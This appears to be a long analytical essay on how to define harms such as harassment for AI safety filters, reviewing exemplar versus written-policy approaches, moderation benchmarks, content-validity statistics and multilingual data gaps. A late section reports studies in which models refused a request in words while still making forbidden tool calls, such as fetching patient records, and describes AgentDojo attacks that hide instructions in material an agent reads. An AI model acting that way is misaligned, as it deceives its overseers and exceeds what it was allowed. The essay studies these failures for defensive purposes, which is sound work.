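For many everyday categories, nobody has managed to write a good definition, although writing one is the obvious way to settle what examples leave undecided. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of games. Some have winners, some need skill and some amuse, but there seems to be no single feature that all games share. He compared them to a family in which some members have the same nose and others the same walk, and called this family resemblance.

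The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the idea in 1975. They asked students to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, such as furniture, fruit and weapons. In every category, at most one attribute applied to all 20 members. The members that people rated as the best examples shared the most attributes with the others. This supports prototype theories, in which people judge an item by how close it is to a category's central tendency.

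Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people compare a new item with the individual members they remember. In their experiments, people learned to sort items into two categories. They made fewer mistakes on an item that closely resembled two particular members of its category than on one that was nearer to the category's average. In the simplest form of their model, the chance of putting item **x** in category A instead of B is

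P(A | **x**) = Σ s(**x**, **a**) / (Σ s(**x**, **a**) + Σ s(**x**, **b**))

where s is similarity, **a** runs over the remembered members of A and **b** over those of B.

Harassment looks like a family-resemblance category. A threat and a demand for a photo have little in common except that nobody should have to put up with either. Examples also convey details of tone and phrasing that would be hard to state in a written rule.

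But these theories describe how people use categories whose boundaries somebody else has already set. The students Rosch and Mervis tested already knew what counted as furniture. Medin and Schaffer decided which items belonged to which category and corrected participants' mistakes. A platform deciding what to prohibit has to set the boundary itself, with nobody to correct it.

The formula also depends on the members of B. If B has no members, the second sum in the denominator is zero and the chance of A is 1 for every item. A list of five harassing phrases includes no members of B, so the filter would block everything if the operator had not added a threshold.

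Medin and Schaffer's model also calculates similarity differently, by multiplying the contributions of separate features, so a single important mismatch can bring the similarity close to zero. If the sender is a friend returning some keys, that fact can outweigh every match in wording. Cosine similarity adds up contributions from hundreds of numbers, so one such fact may barely change it.

Legal precedent is perhaps the best argument for examples, since courts in common-law countries have built areas of law on past cases. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it. Britain's House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to consumers of its products. The facts alone could support a rule about snails, opaque bottles or manufactured goods in general. The judges also gave reasons, and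 three years later another court relied on the case when a man got a skin disease from chemicals left in his underwear.

Precedents therefore have the same problem as sample phrases, but courts can address it because judges publish their reasons, later judges have to explain why a case does or doesn't apply, and higher courts can correct them. A sample phrase such as "I know where you live" has a label but no stated reasons. Class-RAG stores an explanation with each exemplar, which makes its exemplars a little more like precedents.

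### How detailed a written definition has to be

A written definition can also leave a lot undecided. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco AI Defense, which sells protection for AI systems, argue that the usual one or two sentences per category are far too short. They propose a long document for each category, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. It also includes rulings on borderline cases, worked examples, and an instruction to flag a conversation only when all three are unambiguously present.

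The smitten stranger in the table would probably not count as a harasser under this document, because the stranger has no hostile intent. Nvidia's published definition covers content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", which is closer to a definition by effect. The five phrases leave open whether to define harassment by intent or by effect, and companies differ on this.

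Berlin and Swanda compared six definitions each of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Four came from lists published by OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and the industry consortium MLCommons. Cisco wrote the other two, a paragraph and the full constitution. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, applied each definition to 392 HarmBench conversations. Pairs of definitions gave different results for 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations on non-violent crime, but for only 3 to 20 on hate speech.

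Berlin and Swanda attribute the difference to the breadth of the categories. A sentence about attacks on protected groups captures most of what people mean by hate speech, while non-violent crime includes everything from drug manufacture to copyright infringement. That explanation seems right but may be incomplete, because HarmBench has no category for hate speech. If few of its requests involve hate speech, most will be negative under every definition, and that alone would keep disagreement low.

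Four people also labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full constitution. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which three of these people, or three models from different companies, did not all agree about the user's intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

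The gap for harassment amounts to about two conversations out of 392. The gap for non-violent crime is much larger, but a single question may account for most of it. The human figure corresponds to about 118 conversations, and Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar cases, such as someone asking how to download a copyrighted film for free. Only one of the four annotators counted this as a crime, although the constitution lists piracy. The others seem to have relied on their own idea of a crime, and a long definition doesn't help much when annotators don't follow it.

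### Agreement without correctness

In the study, six models labelled 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model labelled the conversations once with Cisco's paragraph and once with the constitution. This table shows how many conversations per 1,000 each model labelled differently from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The results are weighted to reflect how rare harmful conversations are in normal use.

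| Model | Harassing intent: paragraph | Harassing intent: constitution | Hateful content: paragraph | Hateful content: constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Berlin and Swanda report that the constitution cut disagreement by a factor of up to 57. The largest reduction was for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent, where disagreement fell from 22.9 to 0.4. The margin of error on the 0.4 is ±0.3, so the factor could easily be 33 or over 200. For hateful content, disagreement fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 6.

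Disagreement fell for every model and category, so the detail clearly had an effect. But agreement between models is a kind of reliability, and a measure can be reliable without being valid. A narrower definition also makes agreement easier, and a definition under which nothing counted as harassment would produce perfect agreement. If two models each flag only one conversation in 2,000, they can disagree on at most one in 1,000. Cisco's harassment document is cautious by design, and in some samples only 16 conversations counted as harassment under it.

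The harassment document's history shows that this is a practical worry. Its first version had a false-negative rate of 65 percent on HarmBench. Of the 26 requests it missed, 17 asked for defamatory material about named politicians, which the document excluded as political criticism. All four annotators labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models that followed this version faithfully would have agreed with one another and missed all 26, so a search for disagreements between models can't find this kind of mistake. Later revisions lowered the false-negative rate to 48 percent.

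Berlin and Swanda sometimes call a model's answer correct when it matches the constitution. That is a reasonable way to check whether a model follows the text, but it can't show that the text is right. They also withheld the constitutions because these contain harmful examples, so outsiders can't easily judge them. The study is good evidence that a short definition leaves many cases to the reader's prior assumptions. A list of five phrases would probably leave even more, but this is untested, since none of the study's six definitions was a bare list of examples.

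The constitutions grow a little like case law. When models disagree about a conversation, software traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a change for a person to review, and the ruling then becomes part of the document. Even so, the three strongest models still had 191 disagreements on WildChat. In most of those the team checked, the models cited different but real provisions of the same document. One gap found on HarmBench was that the hate speech document didn't address genocide denial.

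### Written policy against past decisions on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues compared written instructions with examples. They relate written instructions to civil law, which relies on codes, and examples to common law, which relies on earlier rulings. Their test set, ModerationBench, has 4,000 Bluesky posts in four subsets of 1,000.

| Subset | How the team chose the posts | Share judged unsafe |
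|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform sample of all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced over nine kinds of harm | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations | 0% |

The written policy, about 3,000 words long, combined a one-sentence description of each label, Bluesky's community guidelines and a set of detailed rules. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators use, so the team wrote substitutes, mostly from the documentation of the image classifier that Bluesky relies on. The prompts with examples kept the one-sentence descriptions but replaced the guidelines and detailed rules with past decisions. The experiment therefore compares two ways of adding to a short definition and doesn't test examples alone.

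On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had the highest F1 under both approaches, 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22. The paper describes the peak effectiveness of the two approaches as comparable.

That conclusion depends on very few posts. At 2.7 percent, the random subset contains 27 unsafe posts. An appendix gives 2.4 percent, or 24 posts, and the published recall figures fit 24 better. With 24, Gemini caught 16 under both approaches. It flagged 29 posts with the written policy and 30 with examples:

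F1 (policy) = 2 × 16 / (29 + 24) = 0.60

F1 (examples) = 2 × 16 / (30 + 24) = 0.59

The two approaches differ by one false alarm. If Gemini had missed one more unsafe post under the written policy, its F1 would have dropped to 0.58. A 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 47 to 82 percent, so these posts can't establish whether one approach is better or the two are equally good.

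F1 also doesn't show that the models labeled more posts unsafe when given examples. By the same arithmetic, Google's smaller Gemma 4 caught 16 of the 24 unsafe posts with the written policy and 22 with examples, while its false alarms rose from 22 to 49. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught 14 with the policy and 21 with examples, while its false alarms rose from about 31 to 57. GPT-5.6's F1 barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.42, although it was applying a noticeably broader definition of harm.

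The near-moderated posts are more informative because 346 of them are unsafe. Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with examples, Gemma 0.81 and 0.82, and GPT-5.6 0.79 and 0.76. This is better evidence that the two approaches perform similarly for the strongest models. The comparison may somewhat favour examples, though, because the team picked these posts for their similarity to the kind of moderated posts that also served as examples. Several weaker models did worse with examples than with the full policy.

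The labels are another source of uncertainty. Two of the paper's authors labelled every post, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They followed Bluesky's definitions and wrote extra rules for difficult cases, but none of them took part as a professional moderator. Their agreement was high by the usual standards, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. However, they initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, which is more than they finally judged unsafe. Deciding a few posts differently would have changed the F1 scores by much more than 0.01.

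Changing the examples had a larger effect than switching between examples and policy did for Gemini. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6 percent when the examples were the past decisions closest to the average for each label, 17.2 percent when they were chosen at random, and 28.7 percent when they were the decisions closest to the post under review. The label descriptions stayed the same and all the harmful examples came from Bluesky's decisions, so different selections from one platform's decisions produced quite different boundaries between harmful and acceptable posts. The label "rude" accounted for 43 percent of false positives, and its description mentions only crude or disrespectful language "without constructive purpose", which leaves much to the reader's judgment.

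Majumdar and colleagues examined the unlabelled posts that most closely matched posts Bluesky had moderated, and judged 34.6 percent of them unsafe. They treat this as a gap in Bluesky's coverage. The figure shows that Bluesky missed many harmful posts resembling ones it had acted on, but it isn't an estimate of how much harm Bluesky misses overall, because the team searched where misses were likely. The 65.4 percent that were harmless matter just as much for an exemplar filter, because they also closely resembled moderated posts.

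Using examples also cost more and took longer. Running Gemini over the whole test set cost about $41 with the full policy and $113 with the examples closest to the average. For GPT-5.6, the costs were $63 and $2,001. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with examples. Most of the extra cost and time comes from putting dozens of posts and their images into every prompt, which a filter that only compares stored embeddings would avoid.

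### Filters that read a policy

Some filters now take a written definition as an input. An operator gives gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator can change the definition by editing the policy. People can also share these definitions. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for this model. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter for text and images with built-in rules that an operator can narrow, extend or replace.

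In a written definition, the fictional platform could say that harassment depends on effect and make an exception for victims who quote a threat to report it. But the filter may not apply that definition correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labelled 46.3 percent of inputs correctly under all of several policies at once. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the model when it reasons from the policy. Enough examples apparently provide information that the policy text lacks, or at least that the model doesn't get from it.

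*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on policies, including some with exceptions. Each policy in the simplest set has about 16 independent rules, and the model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, usually five or six. A harder set adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest uses invented terminology throughout so that a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

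| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Matching several rules exactly is a much stricter test than giving a single verdict on harassment. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, it got 42.3 percent of the cases with exceptions completely right, up from 2.0 percent. Both models are also older than the best ones now available. Their mistakes are still relevant to harassment, because a classifier could make the same ones when a victim quotes a threat. Models matched keywords without checking who was speaking, and GPT-5.5 could mistake a claim for the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else.

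*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested more directly whether verdicts depend on the written rules. The researchers took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rule it broke, so that the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36 percent. Rearranging the rules also lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points. Much of DynaGuard-8B's working definition of harm seems to come from its training, as Class-RAG's did when researchers reversed the labels on the exemplars.

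Training on one fixed set of categories can make this worse. Majumdar and colleagues report that on the near-moderated Bluesky posts, Meta's safety model Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.53 with its own categories and 0.58 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, a general model that they used as its counterpart, scored 0.76 with Bluesky's policy.

### Examples generated from written rules

Another approach starts with a written definition and uses it to produce examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) uses written rules for both restricted and permitted content. In its chemical weapons example, restricted content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, illustrates the distinction with recipes for mustard, which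 are allowed, and recipes for mustard gas, which are not.

A language model then writes requests that span these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team has the text translated and paraphrased to add variety, then trains the classifier on the result. The classifier still learns from examples, but the examples now have a stated purpose. If the classifier blocks a question about household bleach, the team can check whether the rules permit it and, if so, generate more examples like it.

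*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the method on a larger scale, with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, its developers generate harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the intent or framing. In the harassment filter, "I know where you live" could be paired with "I know where you live, so I'll bring the parcel round". This pair shows that the filter's target isn't simply "messages about people's homes", a reading the original phrase leaves open. Such pairs can only settle distinctions somebody has thought to write down. A constitution that never mentions group campaigns wouldn't lead anyone to generate the message about Dana.

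### What each form of definition settles

A list of examples settles at most the labels of those examples. It may not settle even those, because an averaging rule can misclassify the examples it averages and a language model acting as judge can label them differently. The labels of all other messages depend on the embedding model, the threshold or the judge model's training. Examples are still useful for showing how people write, including slang and indirect threats that a policy team might not think of.

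A short definition names the subject and perhaps the kind of harm, and leaves most exceptions to whoever applies it. A long one can also settle the exceptions, and readers can find and correct mistakes in the text, such as the politicians' case in Cisco's first constitution. But the text determines what a filter blocks only if the filter follows it. An operator can test this by deleting a rule, as Li and colleagues did.

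The fictional platform could use both a written definition and examples. It might first define harassment to include any message that would frighten, humiliate or pressure its recipient, and any campaign organised against someone without their knowledge. The five phrases would then illustrate the definition, and the stranger outside the office and the message about Dana could become test cases with known answers.

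## Checking whether the examples cover the harm

The fictional platform now has a written definition of harassment and five phrases to illustrate it, but its staff don't yet know whether the phrases represent the whole definition or only part of it. Psychologists call this check content validation. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) describes the usual procedure. Test designers define the domain and its parts, decide how concrete or abstract the items should be, write a pool of items for each part, and decide what share of the items each part should get. Experts then judge whether each item fits its part and whether the items cover the part adequately, and the designers revise the test.

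No published study appears to have applied all these steps to a safety filter's examples, so the harassment case below is an illustration.

### A blueprint for harassment

A blueprint is a table of the parts of a construct. The platform might list four kinds of harassment and three forms that each can take, which makes 12 cells. An explicit message states the threat or insult outright, an implied one leaves the recipient to infer it, and a coded one uses a sign that outsiders would probably miss. The numbers mark the platform's own phrases, and the other entries are messages that would fit the cells those phrases leave empty.

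| | Explicit | Implied | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | "I'm going to break your arm" | (1) "You'd better watch your back" (2) "I know where you live" | A coffin emoji and a date |
| Insults | (3) "You're pathetic and everyone hates you" | "It's brave of you to post photos of yourself" | A pig emoji under every photo |
| Sexual remarks | (4) "Send me a photo of you undressed" | "I bet you're more fun after a few drinks" | A row of aubergine emojis |
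| Unwanted contact | (5) "I'll keep writing until you answer" | "New number, same me" | A single full stop, every midnight |

The five phrases fill only four of the 12 cells (33 percent), because two of them are implied threats and fall in the same cell. Five phrases could fill at most five cells (42 percent). The list has no coded messages and, more surprisingly, no explicit threats.

A blueprint can be incomplete too. The platform's definition includes campaigns organised against someone without their knowledge, but this table has no row for a message like "Everyone message Dana tonight until she quits". Adding one would bring the table to 15 cells and lower the coverage to 27 percent without any change to the filter. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the operator publishes the blueprint with it. The four-row version is enough for the arithmetic that follows.

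### Lawshe's content validity ratio

In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to turn experts' judgments into a number. Lawshe worked on employment tests, and warned that if professionals couldn't agree on what counts as evidence of content validity, courts and enforcement agencies would probably decide for them. Each member of a panel rates each item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *n*ₑ of *N* members call an item essential, its content validity ratio is

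CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the judges call the item essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 judges call "I know where you live" essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.60.

Whether 0.60 is enough depends on which minimum is used. Lawshe published a table of minimum values, calculated by a colleague, Lowell Schipper, that was meant to rule out agreement by chance. Its minimum for ten judges is 0.62, so the phrase narrowly fails. Neither Lawshe nor Schipper published the method, and both had died by the time other researchers tried to reconstruct it. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky recalculated the table and got a minimum of 0.52, which the phrase passes.

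Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, found the reason for the difference. The 2012 recalculation used a smooth curve to approximate a whole number of judges, but left out the usual correction for doing so. With the correction, and with *z* = 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the minimum is

(*z*√*N* + 1) / *N* = (1.645 × √10 + 1) / 10 = 0.62

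This is Lawshe's original figure. Ayre and Scally also did the exact calculation, which needs no curve. If all ten judges decided by tossing a coin, the probability that eight or more would say "essential" is 56/1,024, or 5.5 percent, and the probability that nine or more would is 11/1,024, or 1.1 percent. Meeting the 5 percent limit therefore takes at least nine votes, so the exact minimum is 0.80 and the phrase falls one vote short. Anyone can check this arithmetic, so there is no good reason to use the lower value of 0.52.

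Under the exact table, a panel of ten needs nine votes and a panel of 13 needs only ten, so adding three judges makes the test considerably easier to pass.

Passing shows only that the judges' agreement was unlikely to be due to chance, which is a low standard for experts. The word "essential" also suits job skills, such as an electrician's ability to isolate a circuit, better than it suits sample phrases. No single phrase is essential to a harassment filter, because "I've seen your house" could replace "I know where you live". It makes more sense to ask whether each phrase is a relevant example.

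### Relevance ratings and agreement by chance

Health researchers often ask judges to rate the relevance of each item when they develop questionnaires and checklists. *Assessment of content validity for a Neonatal Near miss Scale* uses a four-point scale from "not relevant" to "highly relevant". The item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is the share of judges who give an item one of the top two ratings. *Creation and Validation of the Major Pediatric Mitochondrial Cytopathies Minimum Data Set* requires an I-CVI of at least 0.78 for panels of ten or more judges.

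Some researchers then correct the index for chance. If *A* of *N* judges rate the item relevant, the chance of exactly that result from coin tosses is

*P*꜀ = *N*! / (*A*!(*N* − *A*)!) × 0.5^*N*

and the corrected index is

κ = (I-CVI − *P*꜀) / (1 − *P*꜀)

If 8 of 10 judges agree, *P*꜀ is 45/1,024, or 0.044, and κ is (0.80 − 0.044) / (1 − 0.044) = 0.79. *Development and validation of a new tool to measure the facilitators, barriers*, about exercise for people with osteoporosis, treats values above 0.74 as excellent, so the same eight votes that fall below Lawshe's minimum count as excellent here. The results differ because Lawshe's minimum is based on a significance test, while κ only makes a small correction for chance agreement.

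Suppose a panel of ten rates the platform's phrases as follows.

| Phrase | Judges who call it relevant | I-CVI | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You'd better watch your back" | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "I know where you live" | 8 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| "You're pathetic and everyone hates you" | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Send me a photo of you undressed" | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "I'll keep writing until you answer" | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

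The list as a whole can be scored by averaging the item-level indices, which gives 0.92, or by taking the share of phrases that every judge calls relevant, which is 2 out of 5, or 0.40. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nursing researchers used both methods under the same name, and that readers couldn't always tell which one a study had used. A vendor could truthfully report either 0.92 or 0.40 for these five phrases.

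Researchers don't always act on the scores either. In the osteoporosis study, six experts rated 35 items, and the researchers kept all 22 that fell short of Lawshe's minimum.

A bigger problem for filters is that these indices all depend only on the items on the list. Suppose the platform replaced its phrases with five versions of "I'm going to break your arm". Every judge would presumably call all five relevant, so both list-level scores would rise to 1.00, but coverage of the blueprint would fall to one cell in 12, or 8 percent. The 17 concepts in the Stable Diffusion filter, all about nudity, could likewise have scored perfectly as examples of unsafe images.

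The panel therefore needs to see the blueprint along with the phrases, so that it can identify cells with no phrases and, more importantly, kinds of harassment that the blueprint omits.

### Which empty cells matter most

A customer of Amazon Bedrock, who can enter only five phrases, can't fill 12 cells and has to choose. One way is to weight each cell by how often that kind of message occurs, *f*, and how much harm it does, *s*:

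weighted coverage = (sum of *f* × *s* over filled cells) / (sum of *f* × *s* over all cells)

The next table gives invented frequencies per 100 harassing messages, with a severity score for each row.

| | Explicit | Implied | Coded | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 4 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Insults | 40 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Sexual remarks | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Unwanted contact | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The four filled cells account for 60 of the 100 messages. With severity included, weighted coverage is 172 / 327, or 53 percent.

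The weights also change which phrase the platform should add. Implied insults are the most frequent empty cell, with 12 messages, but explicit threats matter more once severity is included, scoring 4 × 10 = 40 against 12 × 1 = 12. The platform could replace "You'd better watch your back" with an explicit threat, since "I know where you live" already covers implied threats. This would raise weighted coverage to 212 / 327, or 65 percent.

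Real frequencies are hard to get. A log of blocked messages undercounts the kinds of messages the filter misses, and user reports undercount coded messages if moderators don't understand the messages and dismiss the complaints. The severity scores are value judgments, and someone who has received "New number, same me" from forty numbers might score unwanted contact at 10. An operator can at least try several sets of weights and see whether the choice of phrases changes.

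### Testing the cells with new messages

A filter may work well in a cell that has no exemplar, because the embedding model might place "I'm going to break your arm" close enough to "You'd better watch your back" for the filter to catch both. It may also work badly in a cell that has one. Bluesky's moderation, for example, missed many harmful posts that closely resembled posts it had labelled. The blueprint shows only what the examples cover, so the operator has to measure separately how far the model generalises from them.

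The usual method is functional testing, which is borrowed from software engineering. Testers write a small set of new messages for each function the filter should perform and report the results for each set separately. The best-known example is HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. They reviewed research on hate speech and interviewed people who work against it, then wrote 3,728 short test cases for 29 functions. Eighteen functions cover expressions of hate, including direct threats, insults without slurs, and slurs with altered spelling. The other 11 cover harmless messages that resemble hate, such as reclaimed slurs and posts that quote hate in order to condemn it. The two academic and two commercial models they tested all had serious weaknesses, and several were so sensitive to keywords that they often flagged messages condemning hate.

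Those models are long out of date, but researchers have since extended the method. Multilingual HateCheck covers ten languages, and HatemojiCheck tests hate expressed with emojis, which belongs in the coded column of the platform's blueprint. XSTest applies the idea to chatbots, using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

Testing by cell matters most for implied and coded abuse, because explicit abuse can dominate an overall score. At the frequencies above, 56 of every 100 harassing messages are explicit, 30 are implied and 14 are coded. A filter with a recall of 0.95 on explicit messages, 0.50 on implied ones and 0.10 on coded ones would have an overall recall of 0.70, even though it would miss nine in ten coded messages.

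Implied abuse is common in some places. For the 2021 paper *Latent Hatred*, Mai ElSherief and colleagues labelled about 22,000 tweets from American extremist groups and their followers. More than 6,000 contained implicit hate, such as irony, stereotypes or veiled intimidation. A filter that relies on slurs would find little to detect in those tweets. Extremist groups aren't typical of social media, so the proportion doesn't carry over to an ordinary platform.

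Functional tests with few messages per cell estimate recall imprecisely. If a filter catches 18 of 20 messages in a cell, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall is about 70 to 97 percent. The tests will also leave out the same things as the blueprint if the same people write both.

### Gaps between languages

A blueprint needs a separate set of cells for each language. If the platform has users who write in English, French and Swahili, its 12 cells become 36, and five English phrases fill at most 14 percent of them. A multilingual embedding model may place a Swahili threat near an English one, but the platform needs Swahili test messages to check this.

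Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked what data exists for Hausa, Swahili and French, which differ in how much they have. They reviewed 21 resources and assessed each language within a resource separately, which gave 25 language slices. The next table shows which of six kinds of harm had native data, meaning text people wrote in the language rather than translated from another.

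| | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Swahili and French each have native data for four kinds of harm, and Hausa has it for two. The scarcity of data in a language doesn't fully explain these gaps, since Swahili has native data on misinformation, thanks to a project about an election, while French has none. The gaps in self-harm and sexual content are probably the most worrying, because people often write about both indirectly, and translating English euphemisms doesn't show which ones Hausa speakers use.

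Translation can also damage the data. One project in the audit used the same process to translate safety policies into Hausa and Swahili, and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policies scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but the project released both. In another resource, a model was given 14 probes in each of several languages, and it refused about 90 percent of them in English and 40 percent in Hausa. Each answer changes the rate by about 7 points, so one or two answers can't explain the difference.

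The number of datasets is a poor guide to coverage. Swahili had ten slices, more than French, but four of them draw on one pool of tweets that different teams relabelled. A Swahili dataset listed at 101,014 items combines three earlier collections. An operator who added all of these to an exemplar library would get far fewer new examples than the datasets' combined total.

The audit covers what data is available and doesn't test any filter. One person rated the gaps in each slice, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together. The audit suggests that operators can find native examples of harassment in all three languages but will have to collect their own Hausa examples of self-harm.

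### From text to tool calls

A blueprint for messages also leaves out the actions AI agents take. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to send email or search a customer database. If a stalker asks an agent to find a former partner's new address, it could reply "I can't help you with that" but look up the address anyway. A harassment filter that checks only the reply would miss the lookup.

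Models sometimes refuse a request in words while attempting it with a tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and tried to talk them into forbidden actions. All six sometimes refused and attempted the forbidden call in the same run. In a typical case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it called a tool to fetch patient records. This still happened in 219 runs where the prompt told the model to check authorisation first. Those were a small share of the runs with that prompt, which made up about a third of the 13,533 runs with forbidden requests, so the failure was fairly uncommon under those conditions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a much larger gap with 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, the model's tool behaviour contradicted its stated position on 66 percent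 of the requests it had refused in chat.

Both studies tested models, and neither shows how a filter would perform. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) provides some evidence on a filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which sorts text into categories of harmful content. On a hand-made set of agent actions, the filter flagged 85 percent of the violations and 9 percent of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, it flagged 54 percent of the attackers' goals and 10 percent of the users' tasks. Ray concludes that a taxonomy of harmful content transfers only partly to violations by agents.

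The conclusion is plausible, but the sample is small. AgentDojo supplied 35 attackers' goals, so 54 percent is 19 of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 38 to 70 percent. The filter also received only the text of each instruction, without the history that would show who gave it, so it could not distinguish a user's harmless request to "send the report to this address" from an attack that uses the same words in a web page.

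### What a formal certificate covers

Testing can find failures but can't prove that there are none. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that whole regions of a classifier's internal space contain no failures. Their method applies to classifiers that end in logistic regression, which computes *z* = **w** · **x** + *b* from a list of numbers **x** and converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with *z*.

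They run known harmful examples through the classifier, record the list of numbers that each one produces, and draw a box around all of them. The lowest score in the box has to be at one of its corners. With *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ as the box's lower and upper limits on number *i*, that corner gives

*z* = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If the score there is above the threshold, every other point in the box also scores above it, and the method certifies the region.

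Suppose **w** is (2, −1), *b* is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If the examples' first number runs from 0.5 to 1 and their second from 0 to 0.8, the worst corner of the box is (0.5, 0.8), where *z* is 0.2 and the score is 0.55, so the box passes. Adding a harmful example at (0.3, 0.2) enlarges the box. The classifier scores this example 0.60 and correctly blocks it, but the larger box has a corner at (0.3, 0.8) with a score of 0.45, so the certificate fails. A certificate can therefore fail because of a corner that no real text would reach.

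Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and built the regions from 10,000 toxic statements. No classifier passed with a single box or with several smaller ones. Some of the toxic statements themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.070, so empty corners don't fully explain the result. The Llama classifier had caught every harmful item in a test set of 100, so the larger collection revealed failures that the small test had missed. But scoring the 10,000 statements is enough to find those failures without a proof.

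The team also tried a softer version, which models the harmful examples as bell-shaped clusters and calculates how much of their probability lies above the threshold. This share was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100 percent, but more than a third of the items it then flagged in the ordinary test were harmless.

A certificate like this applies only to the region that the examples define. When the team built the Llama classifier's box from 9,900 toxic statements, the box contained only 23 of another 100 from the same dataset. A looser region made from clusters contained up to 97, so coverage depends heavily on the region's shape. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that harms absent from the examples, such as self-harm or privacy violations, get no region and no certificate.

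Under the highest-similarity rule, the fictional filter blocks every message with a similarity of at least 0.75 to one of its five anchors. This guarantee for five regions of the embedding space is proven, but it follows directly from the rule and would hold even if all five anchors were about football. A certificate can therefore be little evidence that the examples cover the harm.

### Asking people what is missing

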